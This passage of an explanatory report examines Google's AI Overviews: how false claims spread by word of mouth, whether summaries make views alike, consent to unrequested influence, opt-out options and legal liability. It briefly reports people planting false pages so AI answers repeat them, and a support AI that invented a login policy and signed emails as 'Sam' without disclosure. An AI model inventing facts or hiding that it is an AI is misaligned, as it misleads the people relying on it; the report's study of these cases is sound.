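It is hard to know how much the AI text added. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI, and it describes plenty of other deception, including fake bank balances and video calls with a pretend financial adviser. The alleged scheme also began in February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews.

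### Do people pass on what they learn from AI?

An experiment with chatbots suggests that people are much more willing to believe a false claim from an AI than to post it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,272 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with one of four AI models instructed to argue for or against it. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they were to share it. Because they were talking to an AI, the results apply to search summaries only by analogy.

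Three of the models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points out of 100 when they argued for it. The share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories whatever its instructions. Debunking affected willingness to post much more. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.

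But these were conspiracy theories, which people may be embarrassed to endorse in public even if they half believe them. The headache sufferer's sister has no such worry when she passes on a tip about ibuprofen, so ordinary errors could spread more easily than this experiment implies.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people believe claims that came from AI when another person passes them on. They sometimes do. In the Cursor case, Reddit users accepted an invented login policy from someone who had received it in an AI-written email.

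A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each person who believes a false claim convinces *r* others on average. One reader whom a summary misleads then convinces *r* people, who convince *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total number of believers for each misled reader is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.2 the total is 1.25, so word of mouth adds a quarter to the summary's reach. At 0.5 the reach doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the claim keeps spreading until no one is left to convince.

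Nobody has measured *r* for claims from AI summaries, so these values are only illustrations. The value of *r* is the number of people each believer tells, on average, multiplied by the share of them who are convinced. If each believer tells two people, and each of those has a one-in-four chance of believing the claim, *r* is 0.5. The average could also hide a very uneven pattern, in which most people tell nobody and one person with a popular newsletter convinces thousands. The model also leaves out republication, which can put the claim back into search summaries and mislead new readers directly.

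### Correcting the summary but not the copies

Google can change or remove a false overview, but copies of the claim remain on other sites. Ray deleted her article after people told her they had seen the story in news feeds and on sites that copy pages automatically. By then it had confused at least one reader. In a thread called *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports* (foxyalicia, 2026), a forum user reported finding a detailed account of the January update in Google's AI results. The user had noticed that the update was missing from Google's own list, but that Ray, "purportedly an expert", had confirmed it. Ray replied the same day that her article was an experiment, but this correction reached only people who read the thread.

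Liu's simulation suggests why correcting one source may achieve little. In a second experiment, Liu removed the false detail from many of the models' earlier articles before other models used them as sources. Of 48 new articles, 36 still repeated the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 35 when the earlier articles were unedited. A repeat of the experiment gave 36 in both cases. The other reports among the sources still contained the error, and the models repeated it from those reports.

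Errors spread by word of mouth are even harder to correct. In the simple model, the share of believers who never saw the summary is *r*. If *r* is 0.5, even a correction that convinced every original reader would miss half the people who believe the claim, unless those readers passed the correction on.

Corrections might also spread from person to person, judging by how willing Costello and colleagues' participants were to share debunking. In the same research, an immediate correction brought people's belief in a conspiracy theory below where it had started. But that correction came in a personal conversation straight after the false claims. Someone who reads a wrong AI overview and believes it has no reason to search again, so they may never see a correction.

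Google has also tried to discourage people from planting false claims. After Germain's test, it updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google says the update only clarifies rules it already enforced. The policy is less useful when a website copies an error in good faith.

### Could AI answers reduce the supply of original reporting?

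Accurate pages are the main protection against data voids, but they cost money to produce. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses an economic model to argue that AI answers could undermine the funding for such pages. People who get their answer from a summary visit the sites that supplied the information less often. If the AI company gives too little weight to the cost of producing future content, it will send those sites too few visitors, and information that is expensive to produce may no longer earn enough to cover its cost.

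In the model, this can happen even if every page is truthful, every AI answer is accurate and every user is rational. It can also reinforce itself, because search engines use visits to help judge which sources are good. Fewer visits make ordinary search worse, which pushes more people toward AI answers. Chan's proposed remedies include paying publishers for the visitors they lose and giving extra support to "keystone" topics.

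There is good evidence for the first step. In a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people clicked through to fewer outside websites when they saw an overview. Haofei Xu et al. found that well over half of the pages cited in overviews carry display advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income for the site, while Google can still show its own advertisements beside the summary.

The later steps are theory, because none of these studies measured whether publishers that lost visitors then produced less original reporting, or whether AI Overviews became less accurate as a result. More reporting would not necessarily have stopped Goodey's false update. Several news sites cover the search industry, but they did not report on the update.

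## Are AI summaries making people's views more alike?

No study seems to have measured whether AI search summaries make people's beliefs more alike. The worry is reasonable, because one company's software now answers questions that people used to settle by reading different websites. But most of the evidence for this worry is about sources or wording, not beliefs.

People use "homogenization", a fall in variety across a population, to describe three separate changes: summaries could draw on fewer websites, the text people read could become more similar, or people could come to agree more. None of these guarantees the others. For example, two summaries can cite the same hospital page and give different advice, and people can read the same summary and keep their different opinions.

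### Do overviews rely on fewer websites?

Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, and to little-visited sites less often. They measured popularity using a list of the top million sites from Cisco, a networking company, and counted any site not on the list as little-visited.

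Their supplement, however, shows the opposite pattern, with 23.3% of the domains cited in overviews falling outside the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. Perhaps these totals count each website once, so that an obscure blog weighs as much as Wikipedia, while the main result averages over searches.

Grossman and colleagues, by contrast, found that overviews cited popular sites slightly less than Google's ordinary results did. In December 2025, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 36.5% of the sources in overviews and 37.8% of those in ordinary results. The gap was much wider for the source listed first, which came from one of those sites in 40.0% of overviews and 52.7% of ordinary results. The conflicting findings could reflect differences in method, since the two teams used different popularity rankings, and Grossman and colleagues searched as a phone user in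 New Jersey while Aral and colleagues covered 243 countries. So far, the evidence doesn't establish that overviews favor popular sites in general, although Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cite Google's own sites, including YouTube, more than ordinary results do.

A more basic weakness of counting sources is that it doesn't measure what people read. The average overview in Grossman and colleagues' data listed about nine sources, roughly as many as a page of ordinary results. People given a page of results can open different links and learn different things, but those who read only the overview all get the same text, however varied its sources were.

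### One voice on the page

Aral and colleagues report that overviews have lower "response variety" than ordinary results in every subject category. To measure this, they used software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding. They compared every pair of sentences or bullet points within an overview, and every pair of the short snippets that appear under the links on a results page. The score is the average distance between pairs:

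variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

If an overview has three sentences and the similarities between them are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the variety is 0.3.

A single author's style could make sentences look alike, so the team used software to paraphrase a quarter of the sample, including both overviews and snippets. The gap grew after paraphrasing, and it remained when they switched to a different embedding model.

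However, the measure compares sentences on one person's screen, not the answers that different people receive. If each person got a different one-sided overview, the measure would show low variety even though people saw very different things. A paragraph that answers one question will also stay closer to its subject than snippets from ten websites. The result is good evidence that an overview gives one reader a narrower range of information than the snippets do, but it isn't evidence that different readers now see more similar text.

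### Do different AI models give the same answers?

If all AI models tend to give the same answer, switching search engines won't bring much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and found that the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and many words, so software rates them as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of convergence. The original responses passed that level two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller but still present. In Schaeffer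 and colleagues' own test of 15 models, 604 of 750 metaphors compared time to a river.

People might choose the river too, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 23 freely downloadable models with about three human answers to each of 390 requests in 13 languages. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same, two people's answers averaged 0.657, two different models' answers 0.750, and two answers from the same model 0.857. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

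The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could make them look more alike. The gap in similarity remained when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to the same maximum length, but they report that check only for repeated answers from one model, so the comparison between different models is less certain.

These were the kind of chat requests people choose to send to an AI, and many had no single right answer. The results help explain how a search summary might reduce variety, but they don't measure whether it does. For a question like "can I take ibuprofen with high blood pressure", similar answers are desirable.

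Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted factual claims, which are closer to the content of search summaries. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They scored the variety of claims by estimating how many equally common claims would give the same variety. Four equally common claims would score 4, but if one made up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score would be about 2.6.

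The variety in AI text rose over three years of model releases, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. It was also roughly 70% higher when models wrote from retrieved web pages, as AI Overviews do, than when they wrote from memory. But up to 40 pages from an ordinary Google search on each topic contained at least 18.7% more variety than the best model's answers. Few people read 40 pages, so this comparison better describes what a whole population could find by searching than what one reader finds.

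How much retrieval helps depends on the text available. It helped more with American topics than with those of most other countries, probably because the researchers had searched from the United States. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's answers lose their variety when it retrieves text it wrote itself. About a quarter of web pages already contain AI-written text, so this could make summaries more alike, although search engines seem to filter some of that text out.

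### The same search can bring a different overview

Google doesn't show everyone the same answer. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 searches twice at the same moment and compared the two lists of sources. They then changed the city or the device. In a separate test, they made cosmetic edits to 200 searches, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. The table gives the overlap between source lists on a scale from 0 (no shared sources) to 1 (identical lists), with more weight on sources near the top.

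| Difference between the two searches | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| City | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Phone or desktop | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Cosmetic edit | 0.49 | 0.74 |

By this measure, overviews vary more from person to person than the links below them. Edits that changed the sources more also tended to change the overview's wording more (a correlation of 0.62). But the researchers compared the overviews' wording rather than their conclusions, and two overviews that cite different hospitals may both advise people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen.

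This kind of variation is also unrelated to what a reader already thinks. If chance decides who gets which version, the variation adds some differences between people but doesn't push those who disagree further apart.

Personalized answers could do that, if Google adjusted overviews to fit a reader's history. The only evidence here is a small test in the same study. One of the researchers ran the 100 searches by hand from a signed-in account. The overlap between the overview sources from these searches and those from automated searches was 0.67, the same as the overlap between two automated searches. The account made no visible difference, but one account and 100 searches are limited evidence, and the test compared only the sources, not the text.

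An audit of more than 17,000 Australian search results found that Google's AI overviews were longer and more structured for political issues than for political news (ADM+S Centre, *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds*, 2026). Two people following the same dispute could therefore get a full explanation or a few lines, depending on whether they searched for the issue or the day's events.

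### When the wording reflects what people already think

People who disagree may phrase their searches differently, and each may get an answer that suits them. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian center that studies automated decision-making, tested this with two conspiracy theories in January 2026. One is that aircraft trails come from secret weather or climate programs ("chemtrails"). The other is that "15-minute cities", which would put shops and services within easy reach of homes, are a scheme to control residents.

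Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) report in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that searches with conspiratorial wording, such as "15 minute city segregation", brought notably different overviews from neutral searches. Most overviews for these searches rejected the conspiracy theory, though often just by calling it misinformation. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

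Changing the wording also changed what information was requested, so some change in the answer was to be expected. The ordinary results for conspiratorial searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, so the problem didn't require AI. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' audit of baby care and pregnancy searches found no significant link between whether a search sounded positive or negative and the tone of the overview. Both results can be right, because new parents' questions more often have settled answers.

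Leung and Urminsky measured the beliefs of two randomly chosen groups after they made opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". In a later study, other participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same phrases. They hadn't chosen to consult ChatGPT, but they read a chatbot's answer rather than an overview. The table shows how far apart the two groups' beliefs ended up, in standard deviations (*d*).

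| Subject | Google results | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

(The paper also gives 0.1 for ChatGPT on caffeine and calls it highly significant. An effect that small couldn't be significant with so few people, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

The AI answers mentioned the opposing view but still left people with different opinions. They divided people less than Google's links did on nuclear energy, but more on crime. The comparison is rough because the studies used different participants at different times, but it gives no reason to think that AI text is always more divisive than links, or always less.

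In everyday searching, the divide is probably much smaller, because people's own searches separate them less neatly than the experimenters did. Most people who disagree about nuclear energy, for example, apparently type much the same thing. When participants wrote their own search terms on six set topics, only 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in either direction, and the correlation between a person's belief and the direction of the search was 0.13 to 0.24.

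### How much could a shared answer narrow opinion?

Suppose everyone reads the same answer and moves a fraction *w* of the way toward it:

new opinion = (1 − *w*) × old opinion + *w* × shared answer

The last term is the same for everyone, so it shifts the average without changing the spread. The distance between any two people shrinks to (1 − *w*) of what it was. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is based on squared distances, so:

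new variance = (1 − *w*)² × old variance

If *w*, the weight readers give the answer, is 0.1, the variance of their opinions falls by 19%. Three people who rate a policy 2, 4 and 6 and then read an answer equivalent to a rating of 5 would move to 2.3, 4.1 and 5.9. The variance would fall just as much if the answer were equivalent to a 1 or a 7, so the size of the drop doesn't depend on whether the answer is true or extreme. If only half the population reads the answer, and the answer is close to the average opinion, the variance falls by about 9.5%.

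A *w* of 0.1 is plausible for the first few minutes, because the one-sided summaries tested by Yiwei Xu et al. moved average attitudes about 15% of the way to the end of the scale they favored. But a shift in the average doesn't show that people's views became more alike. If only some people moved, views could even end up more spread out.

One of Leung and Urminsky's experiments shows more directly how a shared search affects disagreement, although it used ordinary Google results. The researchers asked 751 people about caffeine's effects on health before and after a search. Among those who chose their own search terms, people who started one point apart ended 0.64 points apart on average. Among those who all had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", they ended 0.55 points apart. Some of the narrowing in both groups would have appeared even if no one's beliefs had changed, because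 people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. But that can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because people were assigned to them at random. Giving everyone the same balanced results brought their beliefs somewhat closer together than letting them search as they liked.

The result changes if people who disagree receive different answers. For example, two groups of equal size might have average opinions of 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, with a variance of 1 inside each group. If the groups phrase their searches differently and each gets an answer that matches its own average, a *w* of 0.1 reduces the variance inside each group to 0.81 but leaves the gap between the averages at two points. The variance of the whole population falls from 2 to 1.81, which looks like convergence, but the groups overlap less than before, so people in different groups are less likely to share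 an opinion.

If the answers are more extreme than the groups' averages, say 2 and 6, those averages move to 2.9 and 5.1. The gap between the groups widens, and the total variance rises slightly, to 2.02. Personalization could have a milder effect. If each answer lay halfway between the shared answer and the reader's own opinion, people would move half as far, and the variance would fall by about 10% instead of 19%.

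These examples cover a single reading. Nobody knows whether a second overview on the same subject moves people as far as the first.

### Words that people pick up from AI

The best evidence that AI text has changed a whole population concerns its vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked the use in podcasts of words that ChatGPT overuses. The updated paper covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They included only unscripted conversations, because AI could have written the words in a script.

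Researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Twenty-eight of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most became more common. The rise in "delve" was only 9% in a general sample of podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts.

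By the end of the data, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the estimate, although "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as an AI word. Newer models also use it less.

In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

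Both results are mainly about chatbots. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, about when use of "delve" peaked, so they can't have started the word's rise. The results still matter here because they show that people can absorb something from AI text without noticing. Yakura and colleagues also simulated a word spreading from one widely heard source to people who had never heard that source, much like second-hand exposure.

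Changes in writing are larger but harder to interpret. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) argues that most of the growth of AI vocabulary in writing may come from people using the tools, not from a change in how they express themselves. It finds only a moderate, selective shift in speech and suggests that models may have amplified words already becoming more popular.

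A change in wording doesn't show a change in belief. Two podcast hosts can both use the word "delve", one when discussing the evidence for vaccines and the other when discussing reasons to avoid them. Yakura and colleagues chose synonyms because words like "mug" and "cup" mean nearly the same thing. Almost all the words in these studies are neutral, but some terms do express an opinion, such as "death tax" for an inheritance tax. Researchers could track how those terms spread.

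*Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 19 studies of creative work, which found that using AI made people's work slightly more alike, especially in tasks such as coming up with ideas within narrow limits. Participants were working with an AI tool, and the studies compared their work rather than their beliefs.

### When agreement is a good thing

Less variety of opinion is welcome when some of the opinions are false, as when people disagree about whether a painkiller can raise blood pressure. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that evidence-based conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. That research studied chatbot conversations rather than search summaries, but it is an example of AI bringing people's views closer to the truth and so, presumably, to one another's.

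When everyone relies on one source, they risk all making the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who search for themselves answer a factual question correctly 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In a large group, the majority would be right about almost every question, and anyone who was wrong would know plenty of people who could correct them. Now suppose they all adopt a summary that is right 91% of the time. The average person is better informed, but on 9% of questions everyone is wrong and nobody can correct them. Real people's mistakes are already somewhat related, because many read the same popular pages, so the actual loss of correction would be smaller.

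The benefit is harder to see for questions about values, where there may be no correct answer to agree on. Grossman and colleagues asked Google debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. A third of the overviews (33.4%) opened by taking a side, though some covered both sides further down. The researchers did not report whether those openings leaned toward one political party. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary results did. However, their ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites, and a summary can cite a newspaper without adopting its politics.

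## Is it wrong to influence people who did not agree to it?

Influencing people without their agreement can't be wrong in itself, because every newspaper publisher does it. If Google wrongs people by showing them search summaries, the most convincing reason is that it adds text it could leave out and gives people who don't want it no simple way to refuse.

### The case against unrequested influence

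People judge a claim partly by who makes it. Someone who knows that a pharmacist wrote a paragraph about ibuprofen can weigh it differently from one written by a shop or a machine. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A critic could say that readers are less independent when they don't notice that AI wrote a summary, and that showing summaries by default with no way to turn them off narrows readers' options.

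Continuing to use Google is also weak evidence of consent. Onora O'Neill, writing about medicine in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), argues that consent matters because it assures people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She concludes that people should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent. A reader who never noticed the overview has not agreed to it, and withdrawing is hard even after noticing it. Silva similarly thinks that opting in can fall short of an informed choice, especially because experimental features tend to become defaults.

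Google's size makes this question more important. Silva puts its share of the global search market at roughly 90%. Each month, 2.5 billion people see its overviews. If a change in wording altered a belief in one of every thousand of them, it would affect 2.5 million people.

### Newspapers don't ask permission either

Influencing people without their prior consent is not always wrong. If it were, most publishing would be wrong. Encyclopedia editors decide what to include and how to word it, and readers don't formally agree to this beforehand. Search rankings also shaped opinions long before AI Overviews existed, usually without people noticing.

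Searchers also asked a question, which could be taken as agreement to receive an AI summary. Someone who types "can I take ibuprofen with high blood pressure" wants an answer and may not care whether it comes from a link or a paragraph. But they haven't agreed to accept any source, just as someone who asks a librarian for a medical book hasn't asked for the librarian's diagnosis. The argument is much weaker for someone who types a company's name to reach its website and gets an overview anyway.

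A third reply is that the summary may inform people better than the links would, so removing it because they didn't consent could leave them worse off. A doctor can't treat an unwilling patient just because the treatment works, but Google's summaries are somewhat different because readers can ignore or disbelieve them. Nobody has shown whether people generally form more accurate beliefs from summaries or from links, so neither side can base its argument on the benefits yet.

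### Is a hidden author a manipulator?

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Ordinary AI overviews fit this definition poorly because Google labels them, even if some readers miss the label. Cursor's support AI, which signed its emails "Sam", fits better because those emails had no AI label.

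Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead defines manipulation, roughly, as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. By this definition, a false overview isn't manipulative if Google was trying to get the answer right. But someone who plants a false claim for Google's software to find is manipulating readers, and so is a company that deliberately orders a one-sided summary.

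Li and Aral found that telling people an AI wrote an answer barely changed their trust in it. People can still be entitled to know a fact that wouldn't change their minds. For example, a patient may want to know that a trainee is operating, even if they would go ahead anyway.

### One voice, heard everywhere

An overview gives readers one account, while a list of links offers several. An encyclopedia also gives one account, and most people want that when a question has a settled answer. A single account is more troubling on disputed questions, where Grossman and colleagues found that a third of overviews opened by taking a side. The links below the overview still offer other views, but few readers open them.

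An acceptable act doesn't become wrong just because it reaches more people, so an accurate sentence that is fine to show ten readers is fine to show a billion. There is still reason to expect more care from Google than from a small newspaper, whether or not its readers consented. Rival newspapers can correct a small paper's slant, but Google's rivals reach far fewer searchers than Google does.

### Nobody to question

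In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that telling someone something differs from giving them evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and the listener can hold the speaker to it. It is unclear who takes that responsibility for an AI overview. The model can't do so in Moran's sense, the cited websites didn't write the sentences, and Google warns readers that the feature makes mistakes.

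A defender could reply that people learn from thermometers, which can't make promises. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) argues that people can trust objects too, by relying on them without questioning them. Such trust makes sense when an instrument has a good and well-known record. The public record for overviews consists mostly of outside tests that measure different things.

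Thomas Simpson's *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012) describes search engines as "surrogate experts" because they help people find sources worth consulting. A search engine that shows an AI overview also supplies the answer. Readers can type a follow-up question, but they get more AI text rather than an explanation from someone who checked the facts.

Two people who make the same search can also get different overviews, so a reader who wants to challenge one may be unable to find it again. A newspaper's mistake, by contrast, stays in print, and readers can point to it. This matters if, as Silva argues, communities build knowledge partly by citing sources that others can verify or challenge.

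### A default that Google could leave out

Defaults are often unavoidable. A results page, for example, has to list links in some order, and that ranking is a default. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein defend using defaults to steer people toward better choices, provided that people can opt out without much effort or expense.

Comparing summaries to rankings is a weak defense, because a results page has to put its links in some order but doesn't need a summary. When Agarwal and Sen's browser extension removed Google's AI overviews for two weeks, participants were no less satisfied, and hardly any of them noticed. Google still imposes the overviews and makes them difficult to remove, whereas people who would rather not read a newspaper or encyclopedia can easily avoid it.

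That complaint is valid but limited. Readers can still scroll past the summary, and those who like it or don't care lose nothing by being unable to turn it off. People who would turn it off if they could have the clearest grievance.

### How to refuse

*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) explains how to make Google's Web filter the default in desktop Chrome by creating a custom search engine and pasting in a line of code. This removes AI overviews, but also top news stories and Wikipedia summaries. Corbett also lost the search bar's calculator and got fewer search suggestions. Adding "-ai" to a search usually removes the overview, but people have to add it every time, and it works badly for searches about AI.

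According to PPC Land (2026), the filter also doesn't carry over to AI Mode, and people who use Safari on a phone can't make it their default. A determined person can usually avoid overviews on a desktop computer, but inexperienced searchers, who may see the most AI text, are probably the least likely to know how.

Other search engines vary widely. The table shows the options PPC Land found in June 2026.

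| Search engine | How to avoid AI answers |
|---|---|
| Google | No off switch; Web filter |
| Bing | Browser add-on with a switch, or "-ai" after each search |
| DuckDuckGo | Settings, or a separate AI-free search page |
| Brave | A code in the web address, which doesn't remove its separate AI chat |
| Ecosia | A setting, available only in some regions |
| Qwant | Don't sign in; AI features require an account |
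| Startpage | Nothing to switch off; it adds no AI summaries |
| Kagi | AI is optional, but unlimited searches cost $10 a month |
| Yahoo | No switch of its own |
| Perplexity | None; every answer is AI-written |

Microsoft removed an earlier Bing setting in 2025 and released the add-on in June 2026. The add-on also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, so people have to accept that change to refuse AI summaries.

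Some people do leave Google. DuckDuckGo's American app installs rose by an average of 18% week over week in the six days after Google announced more AI search features in May 2026. That shows some demand for alternatives, but DuckDuckGo is small, and installing an app doesn't mean giving up Google.

Google has added other controls that don't turn off overviews, though they are easy to mistake for an off switch. The one it introduced for website owners in June doesn't change what readers see. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), published on November 30, announced a setting that lets people keep their search history without letting Google train AI on it, but people who use the setting still get overviews.

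In the opinion piece *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, Tangermann (2026) argues that Google could very easily offer AI-free search. The Web filter and Agarwal and Sen's extension support this claim, at least for the page readers see. Google's education vice president, Chris Phillips, has said that search and AI are "deeply integrated".

NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reports a possible legal motive for the cutoff. Publishers had sued Google, arguing that overviews were a separate product from search, and a judge dismissed the cases. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, suggests that an off switch for schools would be evidence that the two can be separated. Antitrust experts told NPR they weren't entirely convinced by this explanation but didn't rule it out, and Google didn't answer questions about it.

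### What people did when researchers moved them to AI Mode

The participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode dropped out much more often than those in the other groups. Some uninstalled the extension before the two weeks were up, even though this meant losing a bonus payment. Many others installed a different extension that forced Google back to plain links, using the same code as the Web filter.

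Many of these people disliked having AI Mode replace their normal results page. They gave up money or went to some trouble to avoid it, which is stronger evidence of dislike than a complaint in a survey.

The experiment doesn't show that they disliked AI answers in general. The extension sent them to AI Mode even when they only wanted to reach a website, and they may have objected to the sudden change or to losing the links. At the end, those who remained reported about as much trust in AI information as the other groups. All participants were regular Google users when they joined, so the study left out people who had already switched to another search engine to avoid AI.

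Equal satisfaction with and without AI overviews is not evidence that people strongly want them or strongly object to them. People tend to resist changes they notice, so a small overview box they barely notice could influence them for years without resistance. The lack of protest is therefore poor evidence of consent.

### When the claim comes from a friend

No setting protects the headache sufferer when his sister repeats what she read in an AI overview, and the philosophy of testimony offers him little help. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that listeners should watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or incompetent. His sister is honest and usually sensible, so watching her would not reveal a mistake that came from the overview. Miller and Record argue in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013) that what people must check before they believe something depends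 partly on what they can practicably investigate. The headache sufferer can't investigate the overview if he doesn't know his sister used one.

Suppose a man's sister tells him something she read in an AI search summary. Requiring his consent would be the wrong way to protect him, because she would then need permission to repeat anything she had read, which is absurd. He can reasonably expect the company that put the claim into circulation to have taken care to get it right, and his sister to say where she got it if he asks. Labeling AI answers might help slightly, since Li and Aral found that people were a little less willing to share an answer when told an AI had written it.

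Readers who switch overviews off give other people some protection too. In the simple model of word of mouth, each misled reader leads to a fixed average number of further believers, so if a tenth of readers switched overviews off, the number of second-hand believers would also fall by a tenth. This assumes that those readers are typical, which they probably aren't, because people who bother to switch overviews off may already be the least likely to believe and repeat them. Halving the error rate would help protect everyone further down the chain, including people who have never heard of the Web filter.

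### Deciding together

Simpson argues that the objectivity of search results is a public good, which gives governments a reason to consider regulating search engines. The same reasoning supports public audits, because one careful test can benefit millions of people who can't check Google's answers themselves.

A company can also easily dispute an audit, as Google did with one from July 2026. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15 and gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its lowest rating, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Google called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and pointed out that parents can turn Search off, according to McNeal's *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (2026). Turning off the whole search engine is a drastic way to refuse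 one feature, particularly when 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*.

Google's complaint about the queries would be easier to assess if independent auditors could test a random sample of real searches, with personal details removed. They could repeat the test after each model update and publish the errors by subject. Audits could make the summaries safer, but they wouldn't give anyone a choice about seeing them.

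Schools have tried to make that choice collectively, but Google offers them Search only with its AI features. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, called this an effort to hold districts "hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

The Los Angeles school district removed the overviews anyway, probably with a third-party tool. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that campaigners raised the issue at a board committee meeting on Friday, November 13, and that the overviews had disappeared from school devices by Monday. The district has half a million students, so it has far more bargaining power than any one reader, and voters can replace its board.

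The district made no formal announcement, however, and the change surprised parents and students. Students had no say in the removal, just as they had none when the overviews first appeared. Turning summaries off for a whole group can protect people who would never find a setting to do it themselves, but it also takes the summaries away from people who wanted them, so it requires some of the openness that critics demand of Google.

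## Who is legally responsible when an unrequested answer is false?

Courts have begun to hold Google responsible to the people and companies that its AI answers describe falsely. A reader who believes the same false answer has almost no legal claim. No EU or UK rule that applies to search summaries requires every summary to be accurate.

### The older rule for links

Search engines are seldom liable for what they link to. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that a search company must act only once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), summarized that court's reasons. A search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can't investigate their claims. A duty to check everything could also shut down a service that people need to find anything online.

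The Federal Court of Justice had been slightly stricter in 2013 about autocomplete, which suggests words as people type. The court held that Google is responsible in principle for these suggestions because its own software produces them, but again only after it learns of a possible violation.

American law reaches a similar result through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat a website or search engine as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection generally holds even after someone complains about the information. If a blogger falsely calls a dentist a fraud, the dentist can sue the blogger but can't sue Google for linking to the blog.

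Both rules assume that someone else wrote the false statement. When an AI Overview contains a claim that appears on no website, there may be nobody else to sue.

### A publisher described as a scam

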